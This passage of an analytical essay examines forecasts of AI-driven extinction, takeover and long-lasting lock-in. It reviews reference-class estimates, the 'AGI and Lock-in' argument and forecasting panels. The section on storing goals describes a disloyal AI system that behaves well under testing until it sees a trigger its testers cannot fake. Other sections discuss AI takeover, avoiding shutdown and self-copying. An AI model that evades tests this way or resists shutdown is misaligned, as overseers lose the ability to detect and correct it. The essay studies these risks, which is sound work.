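|---|---|---|---|
| Each invention that could have looked like an extinction threat | 81 | 0.61% | 5.5% |
| Distinct categories of such inventions | 9 | 5.0% | 40.1% |
| Past threats inferred from the share of today's emerging technologies that look dangerous | About 6.9 | 6.3% | 48.7% |

The estimate changes tenfold across the rows, even though the record of extinctions is the same in each. Someone who counts the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb separately gets a larger n and a lower risk than someone who counts "nuclear weapons" once, although the actual risk is the same. The estimate also depends on the prior. A forecaster who began by treating every value of p as equally likely would estimate 1/(n + 2), which is about 11% for the smallest count and 1.2% for the largest.

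The ten-year estimates show that the method takes little account of the passage of time. For the longest list, the estimated risk is 0.54% over ten years and 0.61% over fifty. The ten-year risk is lower because it is based on more inventions, not because disasters take time to develop. It implies a list of 91 inventions instead of 81, presumably because ten of them have existed for more than ten years but less than fifty.

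Freitas-Groff thinks these estimates are probably too high, since they don't account for humans having survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The record is also less trustworthy because nobody could have compiled the list if an invention had killed everyone, so every such list will show zero extinctions, whatever the true risk. He raises this problem for natural disasters, and it also applies to inventions.

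For AI control of resources, he uses the same formula, but with the number of inventions that did transform the world added to the 0.5. The chance of transformation is then about 1% if he counts every historic invention, and 18% if he counts only those that could have looked transformative beforehand. He averages these chances with shares of resources from the other classes, although, as he admits, a 14% chance that AI transforms the world is not the same as AI controlling 14% of it.

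### Two ways to average

Within the species class, the arithmetic mean is about 13 times the geometric mean. (In his detailed section on species, Freitas-Groff gives 8.24% and 0.907% for what seem to be the same two averages, which is a ratio of nine.)

Three of his inputs show why the gap is so large. The share of large animal species lost after a newcomer's arrival is 50% for humans alone, 6.25% averaged over the great apes and 0.11% averaged over all primates. The ordinary average of these three figures is about 19%. He takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 1, 1 to 15 and about 1 to 900. Multiplying them, taking the cube root and converting back to a probability gives 4%. The 50% figure accounts for most of the ordinary average, while the 0.11% figure greatly lowers the geometric mean.

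A geometric mean makes sense if the numbers are noisy guesses at a single quantity, because it limits the influence of one wild guess. But if they come from rival theories about what AI is like, the ordinary average is correct. For example, a 10% chance that the risk is 50% and a 90% chance that it is almost nothing give a total risk of about 5%. His classes look more like rival theories, so the higher averages seem easier to defend.

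Geometric means are also very sensitive to tiny inputs. One of the sixteen yearly risks on his list is the collapse of the vacuum of space, which he enters as 10^(−660). With equal weights, that entry alone would lower the geometric mean to around 10^(−48). He replaces zeros with the next-lowest figure, and he evidently replaced this entry too, since his reported mean is about 10^(−7).

Several of his geometric means are higher than the matching arithmetic means. This is impossible if someone averages the same unequal positive numbers with the same weights. The causes differ from row to row:

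- Deaths from AI systems: nine of the twelve yearly estimates are zero. He replaced the zeros before taking the geometric mean but left them in the arithmetic one. With the same replacement in both, the fifty-year arithmetic mean would be about 0.16%, above the geometric mean of 0.139%. The maximum of 0.10% in his table is also a ten-year figure, and the fifty-year equivalent would be about 0.5%.
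- The 1% limits for past inventions: he reports an arithmetic mean of 31.4% and a geometric mean of 33.4%. The average odds of the three limits are 0.334 to 1, so he seems to have reported odds as though they were a probability. Converted properly, they give 25%.
- Governments and corporations: averaging odds can exceed the ordinary average when some inputs are close to 100%. One of his is the 99.9% of people who are citizens of a state, which is odds of about 1,000 to 1. With equal weights, his seven inputs have an ordinary average of 46% and an odds-based average of about 60%. He used weights of his own, so this may not be the whole explanation.
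- AI's share of the economy: the arithmetic mean of 30.5% is lower than every one of the seven inputs he lists for it, which run from 52% to 69%. He doesn't explain this, and it looks like an error. Their unweighted average is about 58%.

The headline figure of 26% for AI control also looks wrong. It is supposed to be a geometric mean across four classes, but combining the table's four geometric means with equal weights gives only about 5%, and the extra weight on species would lower that further. By the same method, Freitas-Groff puts AI's eventual share at 3.3%, far below the share it would supposedly hold after fifty years. The ordinary average of 16% may be too low, because it includes the suspicious 30.5%. If that figure should be 58%, the average rises to around 20%. None of this changes his main conclusion that AI control looks much more likely than extinction, but the numbers in the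 table aren't reliable to two digits.

### Inputs that have gone out of date

The record of AI systems was the weakest class in 2023 and is now the most out of date. Freitas-Groff estimated how many people died in each incident reported in the AI Incident Database since 1982. He found at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems had killed people, and thought the most reasonable count was below ten. He then fitted several curves to the deaths and extended them to an incident that kills eight billion people. The yearly risk was zero under curves in which large disasters are extremely rare, and about 1 in 10,000 under one in which they are less rare. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit, and he calls the class uninformative about extinction.

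The systems behind those incidents did far less on their own than AI systems do in 2026, and far fewer people used them, so anyone repeating the exercise should start with a new count. More incidents would give a better estimate of how often AI causes serious harm, although a rising count might partly reflect more use or better reporting. They would improve the extinction estimate much less, because it depends on extrapolating from accidents that killed a few people to one that kills everybody.

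His forecasts of automation are also old. They mostly extrapolate from a 2017 McKinsey study of which tasks machines could do, with one adjustment from an April 2023 Goldman Sachs report. He considered them naive even then. Cotra's computing forecast, which sets the speed of the computational clock, predates his work. A few years make almost no difference to the figures for mammoths, asteroids and car recalls.

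Only 0.034% of the AI companies founded since 1982 had a critical incident on record. But if each company carried that risk independently, a rerun of all their histories would have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one critical incident. Freitas-Groff points out that a world with many superhuman AI systems could therefore be more dangerous than a world with one, if each adds some risk. He grants that independence is unrealistic, since the systems might share the same flaws or restrain one another.

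### What readers objected to

One reader suggested that other human species would be a closer match than mammoths. Early *Homo sapiens* competed with Neanderthals for the same food and land, and AI systems might compete with people more directly than people competed with elephants.

The author replied that he had looked into this and could not find a clear base rate. He thought modern humans may have helped to wipe out one of roughly 18 species in the genus *Homo*, the Neanderthals, or about 6%, which was close to the averages he already had. He left the class out because the evidence was so uncertain, but it led him to give the species class more weight. The reader then questioned his belief that climate change had caused most of the other extinctions, since some researchers had once blamed climate for the loss of large animals too. The author answered that most of the human species had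 disappeared much earlier, so the argument that humans were responsible might not apply to them.

There are only 18 cases, so reclassifying a single species would double the rate. The author also excluded species that disappeared by interbreeding with *Homo sapiens*, as he had excluded vanishing languages. That is reasonable for a forecast of extinction, but a group that merges into a larger population still loses whatever social order it had, so a forecaster of stability should probably count those cases.

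Another reader objected that the reasons for doubting the classes were much stronger than the classes themselves. Asteroids and supernovae have no goals, but a superhuman AI might deliberately cause a disaster that would never happen by accident, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere to stop its machinery from rusting. The reader feared that a low prior would create a false sense of security.

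Freitas-Groff had largely accepted the premise in his report, which says that figures from known risks are probably too low for AI because killing every last person is hard to do by accident and easier to do on purpose. The objection is strong against the class of known risks, where the average risk is about 1 in 20,000, but weaker against the species class, since humans also pursue goals. A forecaster who accepts the objection could put nearly all the weight on the species class and start from about 7% instead of 4%.

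A third reader asked whether the exercise had made him more worried about people losing their autonomy. He answered that AI control of resources doesn't rule out human autonomy, because people might still decide what the AI systems do with those resources. His rough guess was that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of the future, a figure chosen as a midpoint between his estimates for extinction and for AI influence.

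### How long AI control would last

Freitas-Groff writes that his high figures for takeover support worries about lock-in from advanced AI. The figures make it more plausible that AI systems will hold enough resources to fix a social order in place, but this support is only partial because none of the six classes gives an estimate of how long such an order would last.

AI systems that control 20% of the world's resources could answer to elected governments, a dictator or nobody, and each arrangement could collapse within ten years or survive for a million. Even his examples show that control of resources doesn't imply political stability. In many countries, governments have kept a large share of national income while constitutions and ruling parties changed.

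A forecast of stability based on his figures would also need estimates of the chance that whoever controls the resources tries to make an order permanent, the chance that the attempt works, and the chance each year after that that the order ends. Data on how long states have lasted could provide a first guess at this yearly chance, but only if AI left the usual causes of collapse in place.

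## The argument that AI would remove the causes of past instability

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could remove the usual causes of collapse. They list four reasons governments have fallen and describe how AGI might deal with each. If they are right, the record of fallen states is weak evidence about institutions run by AI. They don't claim the list is complete, and their argument is mostly about what would be possible, not what people will do.

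### Four causes of collapse

Many states ended because outsiders attacked them. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before it lost a world war. Outsiders can also unsettle a state without fighting it. Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns when an American fleet arrived in 1853 and gave the Japanese government a reason to rearm.

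A world government would have no outsiders, so this part of the argument depends on somebody being able to set one up. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a world government has not been technically feasible for very long, so the lack of one is not much evidence about the future. That seems fair, but unifying the world also turns foreign wars into civil wars, so unification only helps if the government can also prevent rebellion.

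Ageing is the second cause on their list. When an authoritarian leader dies, the successor may want something different, and in a democracy each generation of voters gradually replaces the last. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AGI might speed up medical research enough to end ageing in people. AI systems wouldn't age, and an institution could protect them from accidents and assassins by keeping copies in many places. But this would prevent instability only if rulers who never died also never changed their views, and people often change their views long before they die.

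New technologies and new ways of organising society have also changed what people value. Farming favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism to spread. These changes would stop at technological maturity, when a civilisation has invented every major technology, which assumes that invention eventually runs out. They could stop earlier if one coalition were so far ahead, and had so many loyal AI systems, that no invention could help a weak rival to overtake it, but this assumes the coalition is already dominant. The printing example also fits this second route poorly, because Protestantism gained power partly by converting people who already had it, and a dominant coalition is safe from that only if nobody can convert its AI systems.

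States also fall to coups and revolutions. Sometimes soldiers or police lead the revolt, or stand aside when they could have stopped it. A regime could remove this danger by replacing them with AI systems loyal to its goals. Other revolts succeed even though the regime's supporters fight them, but that would be implausible if the regime were vastly more powerful than its population. Garfinkel expects the same loss of popular leverage to harm democracy. These arguments all depend on solving alignment, the still unsolved problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.

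### Storing a goal for a million years

To last, an institution also has to preserve an understanding of its purpose. The Bible still influences billions of people, but nobody can ask its writers about a technology they never imagined. An AGI could discuss difficult cases at length with an institution's founders, then judge new cases on their behalf. Whole-brain emulation, the simulation of a particular person's brain on a computer, might preserve the founders themselves. The institution's purpose could be almost anything, such as making decisions democratically, banning certain weapons or honouring a particular religion.

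Digital storage makes accidental changes to that goal extremely rare. Take a single bit stored in three places, where each copy independently has a chance p of becoming corrupted. A majority vote gives the wrong answer only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 1 in 1,000, a vote among three copies fails about 3 times in a million, and a vote among five fails about once in 100 million. Similar methods protect calculations, and they scale well, since protecting a calculation with w steps takes a number of steps proportional to w × log(w). The formula assumes independent errors, so keeping three copies on one computer doesn't help if that computer is destroyed. The institution would therefore keep copies in distant places and replace any it lost. This is the least speculative step in the argument, because engineers already use such methods.

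Perfect storage doesn't prevent an AI system's goals from changing as it learns. A system that acts in the world has to take in new facts and develop new habits of thought. If its goals are tangled up with the rest of its thinking, as people's seem to be, learning could shift them even though every calculation was correct. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several precautions:

- For important decisions, start up a fresh copy of the original system and tell it only what it needs to know.
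- Give several fresh copies the same evidence in different orders and see whether they agree.
- Have systems that have learned little supervise those that have learned a lot.
- Test systems in simulated crises, and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

A disloyal system could pass the simulated tests by waiting for a signal that its testers can't fake. For example, it could behave well until someone shows it the factors of a certain enormous number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. The institution could respond by closely supervising any system that receives such an unusual input, or by relying on inspection. Both responses need better tools for understanding AI systems than anyone had when the paper was published.

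If the copies still disagreed, the institution could stop all philosophical inquiry that might change its values and, in the extreme case, all technological progress. This would probably keep the goal stable, but it would also prevent the institution from correcting its founders' mistakes. A well-informed copy may disagree with the original because its values have drifted, or because it has learned something the founders would have wanted to know.

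The alignment problem is somewhat easier here than in most discussions of AI risk, because the AI systems would only need to be about as capable as people, and a dominant institution could ban competing systems, which would let it use slow, expensive methods. But the institution would have to solve the problem before misaligned AI became widespread. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that a failure would more likely lead to rule by misaligned AI systems than to a world where people carry on as before. They don't examine whether such rule would be stable, so a forecaster who expects alignment to fail can't use their argument to predict what happens next.

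### Keeping control

A dominant institution could assign an AI system to watch each person all the time, although the authors consider this far more than it would need. They estimate that renting computing power roughly equal to or greater than a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Another decade at those rates would reduce the annual cost to between about $2 trillion and $120 trillion, so cost would probably only delay such a system.

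The institution could probably get by with much less surveillance. It would need to stop people from building weapons that could destroy it, and from leaving for parts of space beyond its control. It might also need to suppress ideas that could change its AI systems' goals. Of these threats, the authors are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since a single hack might do worldwide damage where power is centralised.

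Natural disasters are a smaller problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century that a natural disaster causes an existential catastrophe. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a million years, so the institution would have to be tougher than humanity. It plausibly would be, because asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, and AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored fuel.

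### Possible for how long?

The authors consider the arguments about storage and dominance solid but are less sure that AI systems would stay loyal. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't show that they have found every source of drift. They are most confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely.

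Staying stable for a trillion years would be harder, because the civilisation would have to leave Earth before the sun destroyed it and might encounter unknown physics or aliens. Leaving aliens aside, the authors think it "more likely than not" that a society could stay stable for that long. They say the arguments fairly robustly support giving this at least a 20% chance.

These figures concern whether such a society is feasible, not how likely it is. A cautious person could accept all of them and still think that nobody will build one, perhaps because countries won't agree on what it should do. The paper describes coordination as a much bigger obstacle than cost. It also gives an unusual reason why people might try anyway. If AI speeds up technology and politics, a person might live through as many wars and power struggles in one year as used to happen in decades. Rulers might then need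 far more stable institutions to survive for a normal lifetime.

### Adding up the hazards

Removing one cause of collapse reduces the total hazard only by that cause's share. For example, a hypothetical state has a mean lifetime of 300 years, and 40% of its hazard comes from conquest, 30% from rebellion, 15% from technological and social change, 10% from succession and 5% from everything else. These shares are invented because the survival datasets mostly don't record why states ended, and the example assumes that the causes act independently.

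| Hazards that remain | Mean lifetime | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 300 years | 4% |
| All except conquest | 500 years | 14% |
| All except conquest and succession | 600 years | 19% |
| Only "everything else" | 6,000 years | 85% |
| "Everything else" plus a new hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year | About 860 years | 31% |

Even with all four causes removed, the state would last only about 6,000 years on average. For it to last an average of a million years, the remaining causes could make up no more than 0.03% of the original hazard, a share far too small to check against the historical record.

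AI could also introduce a new danger. Copies of an AI system share the same flaws, so a mistake in one could appear in all of them at once, and keeping more copies wouldn't help. A successful cyberattack could have the same effect. If failures like these ended an institution once in a thousand years on average, they would undo most of the benefit of removing the four old causes, as the last row shows.

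### How long would an ageless dictator last?

Of these causes, ageing has the best available estimate. In the interview *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a Cox proportional hazards model he had built from databases of political leaders. This kind of model estimates how much a factor such as age multiplies a leader's risk of losing power. When he used it to simulate dictators who didn't age, their average time in power rose by only about four years, from about twelve.

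If a dictator's risk of losing power is the same every year, an increase in average rule from twelve years to sixteen corresponds to a fall in that risk from about 8.3% to 6.3%. Ageing would then account for only a quarter of the risk. Sandberg found that dictators are in great danger at first, become safer as they get rid of competitors, then slowly become less safe, partly because of age. Most lose power to the people around them, and relatively few die of natural causes.

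Caplan disagrees strongly, at least about Stalin. He gave an 80% chance that an immortal Stalin would still have been ruling Russia in 2018, 65 years after his actual death. If Stalin had faced the average risk of losing power in Sandberg's ageless world, that chance would have been under 2%. Caplan's figure requires a yearly risk of about 0.3%, which means Stalin would have ruled for roughly another 290 years on average. Stalin's risk was probably well below average because he had already killed most of his serious rivals, but that is weak evidence for a figure as high as 290 years.

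The average may also be the wrong measure, because the few most secure dictators matter most for lock-in. If 2% of dictators could stay in power for a thousand years once they stopped ageing, that alone would add about twenty years to the average. Sandberg's model couldn't have shown this, because every dictator in the data was mortal and nobody has ever ruled for that long. His estimate is good evidence that ending ageing wouldn't keep a typical dictator in power much longer, but much weaker evidence about the most secure ones.

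It also measures how long one person stays in office, while Caplan's claim about succession is about how a surviving regime's ideology changes. Both could be right. The Soviet Communist Party, for example, kept power through several changes of leader, but its policies changed a great deal when Stalin died.

Ending ageing could make other dangers worse. *Alternation through Death*, a study of leaders' ages and internal conflict, notes that the Soviet Union had widespread unrest under Stalin, who took power at 44. Violent opposition declined under his successors, who were 62 on average when they took office. The two oldest, Andropov and Chernenko, had short, peaceful terms and died of natural causes. One possible explanation is that ambitious rivals can wait for an old leader to die. If leaders stopped ageing, those rivals would have more reason to use force. A handful of Soviet leaders is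 too small a sample to establish this, and the study calls the evidence anecdotal.

The risks that dictators face may also be changing. Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Better medicine may be one reason. Dictators may also have become better at keeping power, in which case Sandberg's older data would overstate the danger from rivals.

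### A small chance every year

If society has a small, fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, it is nearly certain to enter one over enough centuries. *AGI and Lock-in* calls this a solid reason to expect society to stabilise some of its features.

The calculation depends on the chance staying the same. More generally, for small yearly chances,

P(entered by year T) ≈ 1 − exp(−H)

where H is the sum of the yearly chances up to year T. Entry becomes certain only if H grows without limit. If the chance starts at 0.1% and halves every century, H never gets above about 0.14, and the probability of ever entering never gets above about 13%. The chance might fall like this if the greatest danger comes in the first decades after AGI, when one group could have a temporary lead, and the world later settles into a balance between several powers.

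Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that if every stable state that now seems reachable became permanently unlikely, something about the world must already have stabilised. This is true, but it makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds, because a permanent balance between quarrelling countries would count as a stabilised feature even if governments within it kept falling.

Extinction is also a permanent state. If the yearly chance of a lasting order is 0.1% and the yearly chance of extinction is 0.05%, then extinction comes first a third of the time. A forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance that a permanent political order is impossible can never put the probability of one above 50%, however long the forecast period.

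The state might also not be permanent, in which case the world would keep entering and leaving it. An order that lasts 10,000 years on average would eventually end, even though it would look permanent to anyone living in it.

### MacAskill's route to lock-in

In a 2025 Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that a ruling group could start with temporary control and keep extending it, a process he calls lock-in escape velocity. A new world government might at first be able to secure its power for only ten years, but in that time it could develop ways to stay in power for twenty more, then forty, and so on.

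Whether this leads to permanent rule depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose the government has a 90% chance of surviving each period, the first period lasts about ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. After ten periods, or about 10,000 years, it has a 35% chance of still being in power. After twenty periods, or about 10 million years, the chance is 12%. These chances are far higher than any constant hazard drawn from past states would give, but they still approach zero over time. If the chance of failure also halved each period, starting at 10%, the government would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever. MacAskill's argument makes very long rule more plausible, but he gives no evidence about how fast the risk would fall.

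Many of his mechanisms match the four causes, but he adds some that work through people's minds. Rulers might design future citizens, including digital ones, to approve of the regime, which would make surveillance unnecessary. People might alter their own brains or code so that they could never abandon a religion or a party. He also considers a world without a single dominant power. If defence became much easier than attack and stayed that way, each country could hold its territory indefinitely. Two countries could build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them if each could check what the other's systems were designed to do.

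Defence has had the advantage over attack before, but never permanently. MacAskill mentions castles and trench warfare, which attackers eventually learned to overcome. He thinks the distances between stars might make defence's advantage last. Whoever claimed a star system first could then keep it, and the groups with the most power when space settlement began would have a lasting advantage over others.

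To show that people would want to entrench their values, he lists past attempts, such as Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. About 200,000 Cathars died, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. He also mentions Mary I of England, who burned Protestants and made everyone attend Catholic Mass. Elizabeth I banned the Mass a few years later. These examples are good evidence that rulers often try to lock in their values, but in Mary's case, succession undid the attempt almost immediately.

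MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, meaning how much possible futures differ in how good they are, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. That figure could come from a one-in-three chance of an event that settles everything, or from an event that is sure to happen and settles a third of the uncertainty, so it doesn't imply a one-in-three chance of lock-in. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he says he isn't very confident that the events he describes will happen.

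### Competition and decay

Hanson made one of the earlier replies to this line of argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias post about MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He objects that immortality doesn't give anyone control of the world or keep their values the same. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete constantly. Companies, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values often change. Software doesn't age, but it "consistently rots".

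The later *AGI and Lock-in* partly answers this. The institution it describes would restore old copies and test new ones, so it wouldn't depend on immortality alone. But software often stops working because the systems around it change, even when its own code hasn't, and restoring the original wouldn't fix that. An institution could avoid the problem by preventing change everywhere, but this would bring the stagnation that made the claim about millions of years so firm. Keeping goals fixed while still making progress would be harder, and the evidence that an institution could do both is much weaker.

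A reader of Hanson's post added that companies decay as founders leave and the survivors become arrogant, bureaucratic and complacent. Daepp and colleagues found that public companies die at about the same rate whatever their age, which is some evidence against this as a general rule. But ageing can be hard to see in a survival curve, because the weakest companies disappear first.

Hanson's other main doubt is about how one group would become dominant. He thinks MacAskill's case relies on a single AI system rapidly becoming more capable than all of humanity, which he considers unlikely. MacAskill's later essay depends less on this scenario because it includes treaties and defence-dominance. But MacAskill still expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the rest, because he thinks even a small lead would grow quickly during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves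 AI. Without a dominant power, the argument about foreign intervention is much weaker, and the argument about rebellion applies only inside each country.

Competition among several powers might also cause change through natural selection. A reader of MacAskill's summary suggested that if immortal institutions with conflicting values fought one another, the future would be no more settled than the course of evolution. Some institutions might choose to create successors unlike themselves. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise the possibility that AI systems would be equally good at gaining power whatever their final goals, in which case selection would matter less. Even then, a group that wanted to expand as fast as possible would probably end up with more territory than one that wanted to be left alone.

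Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) questions the historical pattern behind MacAskill's book, which compares society to molten glass that is easy to shape until it cools. The review calls three of his claims contentious: that society is currently easy to shape, that people can shape its future values, and that early flexibility tends to give way to rigidity. The last claim matters most for forecasting. Constitutions and religions do sometimes become rigid after a formative period, but many rigid orders later broke down, including most of the empires in the survival records. The historical pattern alone therefore doesn't support a forecast of permanent rigidity, which has to rely on what AI would change.

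Even a dominant civilisation on Earth might not last forever. Hanson expects it to face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also put first contact billions of years away, so alien competition is a problem for the trillion-year claim but not for the claim about the next few million years.

Hanson also worries that attempts to prevent lock-in could cause it. MacAskill's book proposed a "long reflection", a safe period in which people would debate their values before doing anything irreversible, along with limits on how powerful any one country could become. Hanson argues that an authority strong enough to enforce these measures could freeze the world's values itself, and would probably do so faster than open competition. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill warned against locking in today's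 best guesses about what a good future looks like. He thought a coalition of democracies could build superintelligence more safely than any single actor could. A coalition would make it harder for one leader to take control, but if its members agreed on what to entrench, it could also have the worldwide dominance that a lasting order seems to require.

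## What panels of forecasters say

Past cases cannot show whether AI would remove the causes of collapse, so some researchers have asked panels of people to weigh the evidence and give a probability. The best-known panels estimated the probability of catastrophe rather than stability, but some of their answers still depend on how long a state of the world would last. Their answers also show what happens when people who start from different reference classes argue for two months.

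### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would destroy humanity. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the exercise an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

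Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records on short-range questions, and two were domain experts. In an earlier tournament, all eleven had put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 below 1%. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

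The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side. The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The two groups' final forecasts did not overlap. The highest among the sceptics was 2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

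The debate probably explains little of that movement. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to the newly released GPT-4. Only one cited a base rate, having learned more about how often other animals died out after humans appeared.

The average of the two medians, about 10%, would mostly reflect the institute's decision to recruit equal numbers from each side. The collaboration is more useful as a study of why people disagree.

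The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents, when humans arrived. The two groups again differed over whether to compare AI to a technology or a species, and their forecasts were more than a hundredfold apart. The concerned group's 20% forecast is about three times the average that Freitas-Groff got from his species class, so they must have relied on more than the record of other species. They were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. The sceptics' starting point is looser than a strict reference class, because it doesn't specify which changes to count.

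Freitas-Groff had hoped that comparing classes would help people find the source of a disagreement and then argue about that. These participants did find the source, and by the institute's account they could summarise each other's arguments well, but they still barely changed their views.

They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement, and together with the organisers they suggested about 250. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's value with a pair of participants whose initial forecasts were 0.2% and 22.9%. On average, learning the answer would narrow that gap by only about one percentage point. Most of the narrowing would come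 from the concerned group lowering its forecasts if the tests didn't find these abilities, because the sceptics thought a positive result very unlikely.

### A collapse that lasts a million years

The institute defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" that begins before 2100. In such a collapse, world output stays below $1 trillion a year (about 1% of its 2022 level), or the population stays below one million, for at least a million continuous years.

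Anyone who put a probability on such a collapse was therefore judging how stable it would be. Suppose AI killed all but 500,000 people in 2090, and each year the survivors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of growing back past a million. The chance that they would stay below a million for a million years is exp(−100), which is effectively zero. For even odds, the yearly chance of recovery could be no higher than about 1 in 1.4 million. A government would need the same yearly chance of falling to have even odds of lasting that long. The population would also stay below a million if the survivors died out.

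This judgement probably had little effect on the headline numbers. In a separate survey, the concerned group's median probabilities for extinction by 2100 were 12% for AI killing everyone intentionally, 3% for AI doing so unintentionally, and 0.5% for people using AI to do it. These add up to 15.5%, and although medians can't strictly be added, only a few percentage points of the 20% seem to have come from a collapse without extinction. The sceptics' three medians add up to 0.06%, half of their total.

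The definition leaves out a durable dictatorship. In a forum exchange in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, Josh Rosenberg, the study's lead author, explained that the team had wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition, which includes an inescapable dystopia, but could not find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether such a dystopia had occurred.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had objected that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from an AI takeover. By default, he expects the economy to grow massively and whoever holds power to keep some people alive. In one of his scenarios, AI systems gain legal rights, compete peacefully and gradually earn most of the world's wealth without killing anyone. He added that a totalitarian lock-in probably wouldn't shrink the economy or the population enough to meet the definition either.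 A participant certain that a permanent world dictatorship would begin in 2080 could therefore honestly have answered 0%.

### Sooner or later

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI over a thousand years, which included extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

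The table shows when each group expected the trouble to happen. The last two columns show the yearly hazard implied by each group's medians if they are treated as one person's forecast.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics | Yearly hazard, concerned | Yearly hazard, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 1 in 180 | 1 in 970 |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 720 |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 2,900 |
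| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% | | |

(The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100%, because each figure is a separate median.)

The concerned group's hazard falls by a factor of nearly 300. By their figures, a world that gets through the next two centuries without an AI disaster is very unlikely to have one afterwards. This is close to a forecast of lock-in, at least for this one feature of the world, although nobody asked them to forecast lock-in. They may expect people to solve the problem permanently, or they may expect someone or something to end up firmly in control. The sceptics' hazard changes much less, which is consistent with their view that history will mostly continue as before.

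The groups disagree partly about when things will go wrong rather than whether they will, but the institute changed both the set of outcomes and the deadline. Widening the set of outcomes while keeping the 2100 deadline moves the concerned group's forecast from 20% to 35% and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 7.6%, which cuts the ratio between them from about 170 to 5. Extending the deadline to 3023 then cuts it to 1.3. In percentage points, widening the outcomes increases the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer deadline narrows it. Groups with similar totals can also fear very different outcomes. Going by the medians, extinction accounts for a little under half of the concerned group's 35% before 2100, but for less than a hundredth of the sceptics' 7.6%, nearly all of which is for disasters that people survive.

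Timing clearly matters for one question. The institute asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never". Some participants pointed out that displacement wouldn't necessarily be bad.

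The 405-year gap is odd because both groups expected powerful AI this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The sceptics thought that the remaining tasks might still need people for a long time, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also expected robots to lag behind software. Their median forecast was a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

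Forecasters of stability can make more use of history if they agree with the sceptics. If people will run their own institutions for another four centuries, with very good tools, the lifetimes of past states are a reasonable starting point, and few present governments should be expected to last that long. If the concerned group is right, those records stop applying in about twenty years. Neither group's date can be used to estimate how long the arrangements after displacement would last.

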